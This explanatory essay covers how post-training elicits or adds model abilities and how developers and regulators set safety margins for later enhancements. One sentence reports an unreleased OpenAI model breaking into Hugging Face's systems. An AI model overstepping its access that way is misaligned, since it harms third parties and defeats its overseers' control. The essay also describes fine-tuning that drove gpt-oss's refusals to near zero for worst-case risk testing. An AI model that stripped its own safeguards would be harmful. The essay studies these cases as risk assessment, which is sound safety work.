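Nathan Lambert's essay *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, offers one explanation of why methods that need few resources can add so much. He argues that post-training mostly extracts and amplifies useful behaviour that the base model already has. He compares this to Formula 1, where teams start the season with a new chassis and engine, then gain more from adjustments during the year than from switching to the next chassis. One open model's average score rose from 35 to 48 after his group improved its post-training and left most of the pretraining unchanged.

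Lambert's main evidence is how few examples reinforcement learning needs. Developers used to fine-tune models on millions of worked mathematics problems, but reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems reached much higher scores. So few problems seem unlikely to have taught the models that much mathematics. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports large gains in mathematics after reinforcement learning on just one problem.

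*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that fixing the first two tokens of a base model's answer can, without any training, bring its performance close to that of the same model after reinforcement learning. This works less well on hard problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), researchers took eight problems that a base model had failed in all 16 attempts and forced it to begin its answers with "Alright" or "Alright, I". It gave only two or three correct answers in 128 attempts.

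Lambert accepts that post-training can teach specific skills, as opponents of this view hold, but he considers eliciting existing skills far more efficient for now. He also notes that researchers seldom know whether a skill is entirely new to a model or was somewhere in its pretraining data.

### Comparing models over many attempts

If training only elicits, the base model should be able to solve the same problems when it has enough attempts. Researchers test this with pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* each time, its chance of solving it at least once is

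pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

A problem that a model solves only 1% of the time therefore has a 92% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts.

Training can raise a model's score when it gets one attempt at each problem but lower its score when it gets many. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. With one attempt per problem, the average score rises from 6% to 45%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model will solve only A.

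Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained with reinforcement learning beat their base models when each had one attempt at a problem, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. This happened in mathematics, programming and questions about images. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

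More attempts also mean more chances to guess a number correctly. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's reasoning on 25 school mathematics questions that it had solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. For 24 of them, at least one correct answer followed from valid reasoning. The pattern was the same in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test.

The gap between the base model's pass@256 and the trained model's score on one attempt gives a rough estimate of headroom, because a method that made the base model's rare successes reliable would close it. Yue and colleagues tried six reinforcement-learning algorithms on competition mathematics, and all of them left gaps of 42.6 to 43.9 points. The estimate leaves out any abilities that training could add beyond the base model's own. It also assumes that training can make every rare success reliable, but outside mathematics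 and programming there may be no way to tell which of the 256 answers is right.

A fall in pass@*k* doesn't mean that a model has learned nothing new. Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Beyond*, separate two rates:

- The expansion rate is the share of problems that the trained model solves within *k* attempts and the base model does not.
- The shrinkage rate is the share that the base model solves and the trained model does not.

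The change in pass@*k* equals expansion minus shrinkage, so a model that gains 5% of the problems and loses 12% falls by 7 points despite its expansion. To measure expansion alone, Mayilvahanan and colleagues collected 181 high-school-level competition problems, each of which at least one model in their study had failed 1,024 times. Stronger models solved them, confirming the answers. Several small models trained with reinforcement learning did poorly on these problems. Two newer Qwen3 models did better, possibly because their training data was more similar to the test.

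Failing a problem 1,024 times does not prove that a model cannot solve it, since a model that succeeds on 0.1% of attempts still has about a 36% chance of failing that many times in a row. Choosing problems by their results creates a further bias. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports on 29 problems that a base model failed in a single attempt using its most probable answer, and that reinforcement learning had apparently fixed. The base model solved all 29 when it had 64 attempts at each. When it sampled its answers at random, it got 23.5% of them right on the first try, so many were never far beyond its ability.

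### Training that adds abilities

Ordinary reinforcement learning has difficulty going beyond the base model because it learns from successful attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains that when no attempt at a problem is correct, training has nothing to reinforce. If a model succeeds 0.5% of the time and makes 16 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 8%. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) gives a mathematical version of this barrier for rewards that depend only on the final outcome. In the worst case, any post-training method may have to check exponentially many answers to improve significantly on the base model. This result does not show how often real tasks resemble the worst case.

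Partial credit can get round the problem. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, created programming puzzles in a language of their own, so the model could not have seen any during pretraining. Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each. Sun and colleagues trained it in two stages:

1. For about 100 steps, the reward was the share of a puzzle's tests that the program passed. The model began to earn partial credit but still solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles completely.
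2. The reward then went only to programs that passed every test. For about 450 steps, the success rate stayed below 1%, after which it rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

Training with the second reward alone failed. This is strong evidence of a new ability, because the base model succeeded in at most about one in 4,000 attempts. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar effect in a 1.7-billion-parameter model, which produced a target answer about 0.5% of the time at first and nearly 50% after training with partial rewards. Training with all-or-nothing rewards failed.

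Longer training may also help. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, a short run mainly taught the model to format its answers. When the researchers restarted training from an apparent plateau and continued for 2,000 steps, accuracy under lenient marking rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. They describe this as a modest improvement in reasoning beyond what elicitation alone provides.

### How the ceiling differs by task

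Some of the disagreement comes from studying different tasks. Yue and colleagues used mathematics and programming, which are common in pretraining data, and the base models had high pass@*k* scores. Sun and colleagues used a language that did not exist before their experiment.

The ceiling can also change with difficulty within one task. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) tested a model that reads images on finding paths through mazes. On mazes of fewer than five steps, the base model's success rose with more attempts, so reinforcement learning could have just made rare solutions more common. On longer mazes with at least two turns, the base model never succeeded in up to 512 attempts. After training, the model could handle paths of about six steps instead of two, and it solved about 10% of the two-turn mazes. Testing only short mazes would have supported the elicitation view,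 despite the evidence against it from longer ones.

Enhancements that bring in outside information are not limited by the base model in the same way. Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the written reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1 scored well above its base model however many attempts both had. A search tool can likewise supply a fact missing from the pretraining data, which more attempts would produce only by luck. The ceiling therefore depends on the task, the training method and the information the enhancement adds.

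### What the two views predict about breadth

If post-training mainly elicits abilities the base model already has, its gains should be broad but limited. A small amount of training on almost any subject could bring out habits that help in many others. This would explain why Ren and colleagues' training on a number game improved programming and science. On each task, the gain would level off near what the base model can do in many attempts. Different enhancements would increasingly overlap as they drew on the same unused ability. Raising the limit on many tasks at once would require a better base model.

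If post-training mainly teaches new skills, its gains could go further but should be narrower, because each skill needs its own problems and rewards. Sun and colleagues tested how well taught skills transfer, using programs that simulate bouncing balls. Models that had learned to handle rotating containers and rotating objects separately could often handle both together. They also coped with smaller containers and more frequent collisions, although scores fell as the problems became more complex. They mostly failed when a problem required a different kind of solution, such as recognising a special starting position that makes the motion repeat forever.

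Both processes can occur in the same model. Early training could bring out abilities that help with many tasks, and later training could add narrower ones that take more resources to develop. Gains would then narrow as fewer easily elicited abilities remained, even if the score on each trained task kept rising.

The two views differ most clearly on tasks that the base model never solves and the training does not cover. The elicitation view predicts no gain there, while the teaching view allows one if the task combines skills the model has learned. Researchers could measure the base model's pass@*k* on many tasks, train it on different ones, and then compare the gains on the tasks it sometimes solved with the gains on those it never solved. However, the training runs in *What Will Post-Training Fix?* showed that occasional success is an imperfect guide to the size of the gain.

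## Forecasting danger and setting a safety margin

A model's room to improve through later enhancements matters most for safety when it is in the skills that a harmful project needs. Such a project usually takes several steps, so the danger depends on which steps the enhancements improve and how hard the remaining ones are. Nobody can know this when a developer releases a model. A safety margin allows for this uncertainty by imposing restrictions before the model reaches the level judged dangerous.

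### How narrow gains combine

Suppose a harmful project has five steps and a model succeeds at each half the time. If the steps are independent, meaning that success at one doesn't change the odds at another, the chance of completing all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. The table shows how this chance grows as each added enhancement raises the success rate at a different step to 90%.

| Steps raised to 90% | Project succeeds if the other steps are at 50% | Project succeeds if one step stays at 2% |
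|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 6% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 10% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 18% | 0.7% |
| 4 | 33% | 1.3% |
| 5 | 59% | – |

In the middle column, each enhancement multiplies the chance of success by 1.8. The first adds less than 3 percentage points, but the fifth adds 26. Someone who tested each enhancement alone would see a rise from 3% to 6% every time and might not expect the five together to reach 59%. This can happen even if each enhancement helps with only one step, as long as together they cover the right steps.

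Five enhancements that all improve the same step help much less. They can't raise that step's chance of success above 100%, so they can at most double the project's chance of success, to 6%.

The last column shows the effect of one very hard step. Improving the other four steps raises the project's chance of success to only about 1%. If a further enhancement raises the model's success rate on the hard step from 2% to 50%, the project's chance of success rises to 33%, about 25 times as high, but the model's average score over the five steps rises only from 72% to 82%. A forecast based on average scores could therefore miss the most dangerous improvement.

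### Where the independence assumption fails

Multiplying is correct if each figure is the chance of completing a step once the earlier steps have succeeded. Benchmarks usually measure each skill from a fresh start, so multiplying those scores can underestimate or overestimate the chance of completing all the steps.

Multiplying the average success rates of the steps gives too low an estimate when the same weakness causes failures at every step. Suppose a project has five steps, and half of all attempts have a 90% chance of success at each step while the other half have a 10% chance, perhaps because some users are much more skilled than others. The average for each step is 50%, so multiplying gives 3% for the whole project, but it actually succeeds 30% of the time. If the weakness is in the model, a single enhancement that removes it can improve all five steps.

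The result is also too low if people can try again. With three independent attempts at each step, a 50% chance becomes 87.5%, and the project succeeds 51% of the time. Even a step with a 2% chance of success reaches about 50% after 34 attempts. But trying again helps only if the person can tell that the step has failed and is able to make another attempt. It doesn't help if the model makes the same mistake each time.

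Errors that carry over between steps make the result too high, because an early step may pass its own test but leave material or information too poor for the next one. Enhancements can also interfere with each other. If one raises a step from 50% to 90% but lowers another from 50% to 25%, the project becomes slightly less likely to succeed. A user can avoid this interference by using a different specialist model for each step.

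Finally, someone who can't get past a step even with the model's help may hire an expert or choose a plan that doesn't need that step. The calculation is therefore better for identifying the skills to watch than for estimating the probability of harm.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss, so anyone can download the model and train it further. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried, before the release, to make the model as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The researchers assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills, suitable data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but who could not train such a model from scratch.

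A short stage of reinforcement learning brought the model's refusals of unsafe requests close to 0% without reducing its general abilities. Wallace and colleagues then used more reinforcement learning to produce one version for biology and another for cybersecurity. They compared both with OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below its "High" level of danger. A model at the "High" level in biology could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

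| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the training | Large gains on many tests | A slight gain on professional-level problems, within the margin of error |
| Compared with o3 | One point better on one internal test and worse on the others; similar on average in external tests | No better on any test |
| Main remaining weakness | Finding errors in laboratory procedures | General skill at long tasks |

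Most of the biology gain came from removing refusals and using a web browser. Majority voting over several answers added nothing. In the external tests, run with the non-profit SecureBio, the biology version scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek-R1 with browsing. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to what open models could already do in biology.

The cybersecurity version had less to gain because the original model never refused these tests and browsing seldom helped. Fine-tuning on successful attempts and choosing among several possible actions each added no more than four points. In simulated computer networks, every model failed unless it had hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of the professional-level problems. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching public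 code for flaws, but doing so against a live system would probably attract attention.

The cybersecurity failures are a good example of steps that aren't independent. In most of them, the model misjudged time limits, handled tools badly or gave up on promising approaches too soon. These habits have little to do with security and would affect every stage of an attack. The most dangerous enhancement for such a model may therefore be ordinary training on long tasks, like the training Ritchie and colleagues did with office work. Developers have strong commercial reasons to do this training.

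Events over the following year fit this explanation. In 2025, Wallace and colleagues placed every model they evaluated well below High in cybersecurity. In August 2026, OpenAI's tests of its unreleased model Astra found significant advances in both agentic coding and cybersecurity, and OpenAI could no longer rule out "Critical", the level above High, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). This doesn't establish that one skill's improvement caused the other's, and Astra differs from gpt-oss in much more than its post-training.

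The gpt-oss study probably underestimates the worst case, because its training datasets were small, its scaffolds were simple, and it could test only methods that existed in 2025. It also produced separate versions for the two fields, so it doesn't show what one model with both enhancements could do. However, the researchers used OpenAI's own training software, which few outside attackers could match. They also checked whether gpt-oss was held back by its pretraining data, in which OpenAI had roughly halved the share of some biology material. The model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, whose data had not been reduced in this way, so putting the material back may bring no quick gain.

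OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concludes from this that tests of any open model should include a reasonable range of changes that a malicious person could make to it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and agreed that gpt-oss had not reached High in either field.

### A laboratory trial with novices

Test scores can also exaggerate danger, because a person has to turn the model's answers into results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. They worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google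 DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous requests switched off.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. Models of this generation already outperformed experts on some biology benchmarks, so the trial is good evidence that skill on benchmarks does not necessarily lead to success in the whole project.

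The result is weaker evidence that the models gave no help. So few people finished that the data are consistent with models having any effect from lowering the chance of completion by 76% to making it 2.6 times as high. Participants with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues tracked within the tasks. After seeing the results, the researchers added an analysis that pooled all the tasks. They estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

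The five-step calculation helps explain how steady progress can leave the final result unchanged. If the gain in cell culture was real and the models helped with nothing else, completion would rise by a factor of 68.8/55.3, or 1.24. That is about one extra success among 77 people, which is too small a difference for a trial of this size to detect.

The models' help also varied by task. They gave participants usable instructions for cell culture but often gave incorrect technical details for another core task. The group using the models asked for its first materials sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to ask for the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

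The tasks in the trial were not fully independent either. Participants could repeat a task as often as they liked and work on several at once. Differences in skill would also make participants who succeeded at one task more likely to succeed at another.

The models in the trial are now more than a year old, and participants had only four hours of training in using them. Better models could remove the errors, and more practised users could get more out of the same models. The result is a reason to test whole projects as well as separate skills, but it can't show how much a model from late 2026 would help.

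### How to set a safety margin

A developer can set a margin in five steps:

1. Work out which steps a harmful project would need and which of them the model is worst at.
2. Test those skills with the best enhancements available, on a version of the model that doesn't refuse.
3. Estimate how much later enhancements will improve the same skills before the next test.
4. Set a trigger below the dangerous level by at least that amount, and bring in safeguards when the model reaches it.
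5. Test again on a schedule, and sooner if an important new enhancement appears.

If the score on a test rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, the trigger is

trigger = *D* − *s* × *t* × log₁₀ *G* − *e*,

where *D* is the dangerous score, *s* is the number of points that a tenfold increase in compute adds, and *G* is the yearly growth in the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) on that skill. The time *t*, in years, has to cover both the wait until the next test and the time needed to put safeguards in place. The last term, *e*, is the test's margin of error.

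Suppose that a score of 60% on the hardest step is dangerous and that each tenfold increase in compute adds 20 points. The developer tests every six months, needs three months to introduce safeguards and has a margin of error of 6 points. Lifland and colleagues estimated that all enhancements combined give between 4-fold and 40-fold growth per year, with a central value of 10-fold. The table uses those rates.

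| Growth in CEG per year | CEG over nine months | Points allowed for later gains | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 2.8 | 9 | 45% |
| 10-fold | 5.6 | 15 | 39% |
| 40-fold | 16 | 24 | 30% |

The trigger varies by 15 points because nobody knows how much enhancements overlap. The growth rates are also averages over many tasks, whereas setting the margin requires a figure for one dangerous skill. Unless gains from other training transfer to that skill, it may not improve until someone works on it, and then it may improve suddenly.

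Past gains can also be a poor guide to future ones. METR's experiment of March 2024 raised GPT-4's score by only 8 points, which would have supported a small safety margin shortly before reasoning training arrived. But a large margin restricts models that would have remained harmless.

### How developers have set their margins

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, came closest to this calculation. It called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute, a measure similar to the CEG, between a tested model and the dangerous level. Later versions replaced this figure with judgement.

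| Version | Buffer | Schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Sixfold | Tests every three months |
| October 2024 to early 2026 | No number; informal forecasts | Tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of new enhancements |
| July 2026 | No number | Risk Reports every three to six months |

In its published history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer. The company relied on observation and rough predictions because its methods could not give confident ones. Some tests also left out basic enhancements, such as chain-of-thought prompting and choosing the best of several answers. A sixfold buffer may have been too small anyway. Ho and Berg roughly estimate that reasoning training gives a CEG of about 10 on mathematics and science tests, which would exceed the buffer by itself.

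Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still addressed later enhancements directly. It required Anthropic to show that a model was unlikely to reach a dangerous level without surprising advances in "widely accessible" enhancements, meaning those that a moderately resourced group could use. Otherwise, Anthropic would treat the model as having passed the threshold. The policy also called for a new assessment after six months of enhancements, measured in calendar time because Anthropic had no better measure of their effect. Six months with little progress therefore counted the same as six months with a breakthrough, although a large jump in test performance would also have led to a new assessment.

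The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), requires regular Risk Reports on the company's models and a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. The reports must cover test results, safeguards and the remaining risk, but the list of required contents doesn't include a forecast of later enhancements. Anthropic also separates its own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following the recommendations on its own. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the reports make the company more transparent but still rely largely on its own account of itself.

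Anthropic had found it increasingly hard to rule out danger even before this rewrite took effect. In February 2026, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating AI research, but said the decision was more subjective than it would like. A precise buffer offers little protection when measurements are this uncertain, because the developer doesn't know how far the model is from the threshold.

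Google DeepMind's 2024 *Frontier Safety Framework* took a similar approach to Anthropic's first policy. The company aimed to repeat its tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. It planned to set its early warnings low enough to leave a safety buffer before a model reached a dangerous level.

OpenAI has relied more on fixed levels. OpenAI (2023) presented its first Preparedness Framework as a way to "track, evaluate, forecast, and protect against" catastrophic risks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced that High-level models need safeguards before release and that Critical-level models also need them during development.

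OpenAI creates a safety margin by acting before it is sure. When it couldn't rule out the Critical level for Astra in August 2026, it restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and paused work that didn't meet the stricter rules. OpenAI had taken the same approach to biology in 2025, according to Help Net Security. This margin grows with the uncertainty of the tests. When the company is confident in a test result, it has no margin for enhancements that appear later unless it adds an allowance for them.

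Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework after its doubts about Astra and after another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* adds that OpenAI would apply tougher safeguards when scaling up post-training. With that change, OpenAI recognises post-training as a source of danger in its own right.

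By November 2026, OpenAI was evaluating models and safeguards at each stage, from training to internal use to release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model needs a safety review before moving to the next stage, and that the company trains its leading models without live internet access. OpenAI had also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. These reviews can catch the effects of OpenAI's own post-training but can't measure what a user's new scaffold will add after release, so a margin for outside enhancements is still necessary.

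### Closed models and released weights

If somebody discovers a powerful enhancement, a company that keeps its model's weights private can test the model again, block certain requests, limit fine-tuning or withdraw the model. Its safety margin therefore has to last only until the next test and the safeguards that follow. Once a developer has released the weights, it can't apply these measures to copies that other people hold. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that there is no meaningful way to intervene after such a release.

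Under the trigger formula, if the margin has to last three years instead of nine months, the allowance for 4-fold yearly growth is 36 points, and the trigger in the earlier example falls from 45% to 18%. At 10-fold growth, the allowance is 60 points and the trigger falls below zero, so even a model that always failed the test would be too risky to release. These figures probably overstate the problem, because gains on one base model should slow as the model has less room to improve. They also assume that someone will apply every new enhancement to an old model, when a newer open model may be easier to use.

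Wallace and colleagues dealt with this partly by comparing gpt-oss with other open models. If a release adds almost nothing to what people can already download, withholding it does little good. But they warn that a series of such releases could reach the High or Critical level without any single one making a clear difference. A developer that releases weights should therefore set an absolute limit as well.

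Closed models can lose their advantage through theft. Anthropic's 2025 policy left a margin in case someone stole a model, or modified it through one of the company's fine-tuning products, in the months after testing. Anthropic noted that a model with released weights might never pass its tests of resistance to misuse, because fine-tuning easily removes safeguards. A hosted model that anyone can fine-tune without supervision has nearly the same weakness, though the company can still close the service.

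### Rules based on training compute

Some laws use training compute to determine which models need extra oversight. Compute is fairly easy to estimate, and a developer knows it before training begins. But it is a poor measure of enhancements that use little compute. Suppose a law applies above 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the European Union presumes that a model poses a systemic risk. If a model took 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, fine-tuning that uses 1% as much compute and has a CEG of 10 would make it perform on the relevant task like one trained with 5 × 10²⁵. The recorded compute would rise only to 5.05 × 10²⁴, about half the legal threshold.

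Many enhancements use no training compute. Changing the scaffold raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by 36 points at the highest effort setting, but the model's total under a rule that counts training operations would stay the same.

In the EU, a company that modifies somebody else's general-purpose AI model becomes its legal "provider", with duties of its own, if the modification used more than a third of the compute that went into the original. The European Commission (2025) set out this rule in its guidelines on general-purpose AI models under the AI Act. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that companies will become providers this way only in exceptional circumstances.

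The guidelines' underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a law firm's analysis, describes the one-third figure as an indicative criterion for such a change. A dangerous enhancement that falls below the compute threshold could therefore, in principle, still count as a significant change.

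The one-third threshold excludes almost all the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵. Fine-tuning with 1% of the original compute would use 3 × 10²³, less than a thirtieth of that. The threshold would cover training on the scale of Cursor's later coding model. If 85% of that model's compute came after the base model, the additional training used more than five times as much compute as the original.

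The law firm Freshfields explains that if a modifier doesn't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it, the threshold becomes a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others. This can make the rule stricter. If the original model took 10²⁶ operations, for example, the substitute threshold is a tenth of the true one, though fine-tuning with 1% of the original compute would still stay below it.

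According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, someone who becomes a provider by modifying a model needs, for most models, to cover only the modification in the documentation, training data summary and copyright policy. If the model has systemic risk, they must meet all the obligations for such models and notify the Commission.

The one-third test doesn't apply to later training by the original developer. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), another law firm's summary, explains that fine-tuning by the original provider, however extensive, is part of the same model's lifecycle. If SemiAnalysis is right that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base model, these might all count as one model under this reading. The provider's duties would continue throughout, but the amount of post-training compute would not by itself create a new model with new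 duties.

The threshold for modifiers is high because, as a Commission spokesperson told The Stack, many European businesses only adapt existing models and should not be "unduly burdened" for small changes. A much lower threshold would cover thousands of harmless adaptations and still miss every prompt and scaffold. Dangerous enhancements can also accumulate across several companies. If five companies in turn each add training that uses 10% of the original compute, and each counts only its own share, all five stay below the threshold even though the final model has had 50% more training.

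Capability tests would catch more of these cases, because they measure the combined effect regardless of how much compute it took. But they are expensive, and a small company may not be able to test for biological or cyber risks safely. Regulators could keep compute as a first filter and require tests when an enhancement greatly improves a skill that a harmful project depends on. The EU's question about significant changes in capability allows for this approach, but someone who modifies a model using less compute than the threshold has little reason to run the tests needed to answer it.
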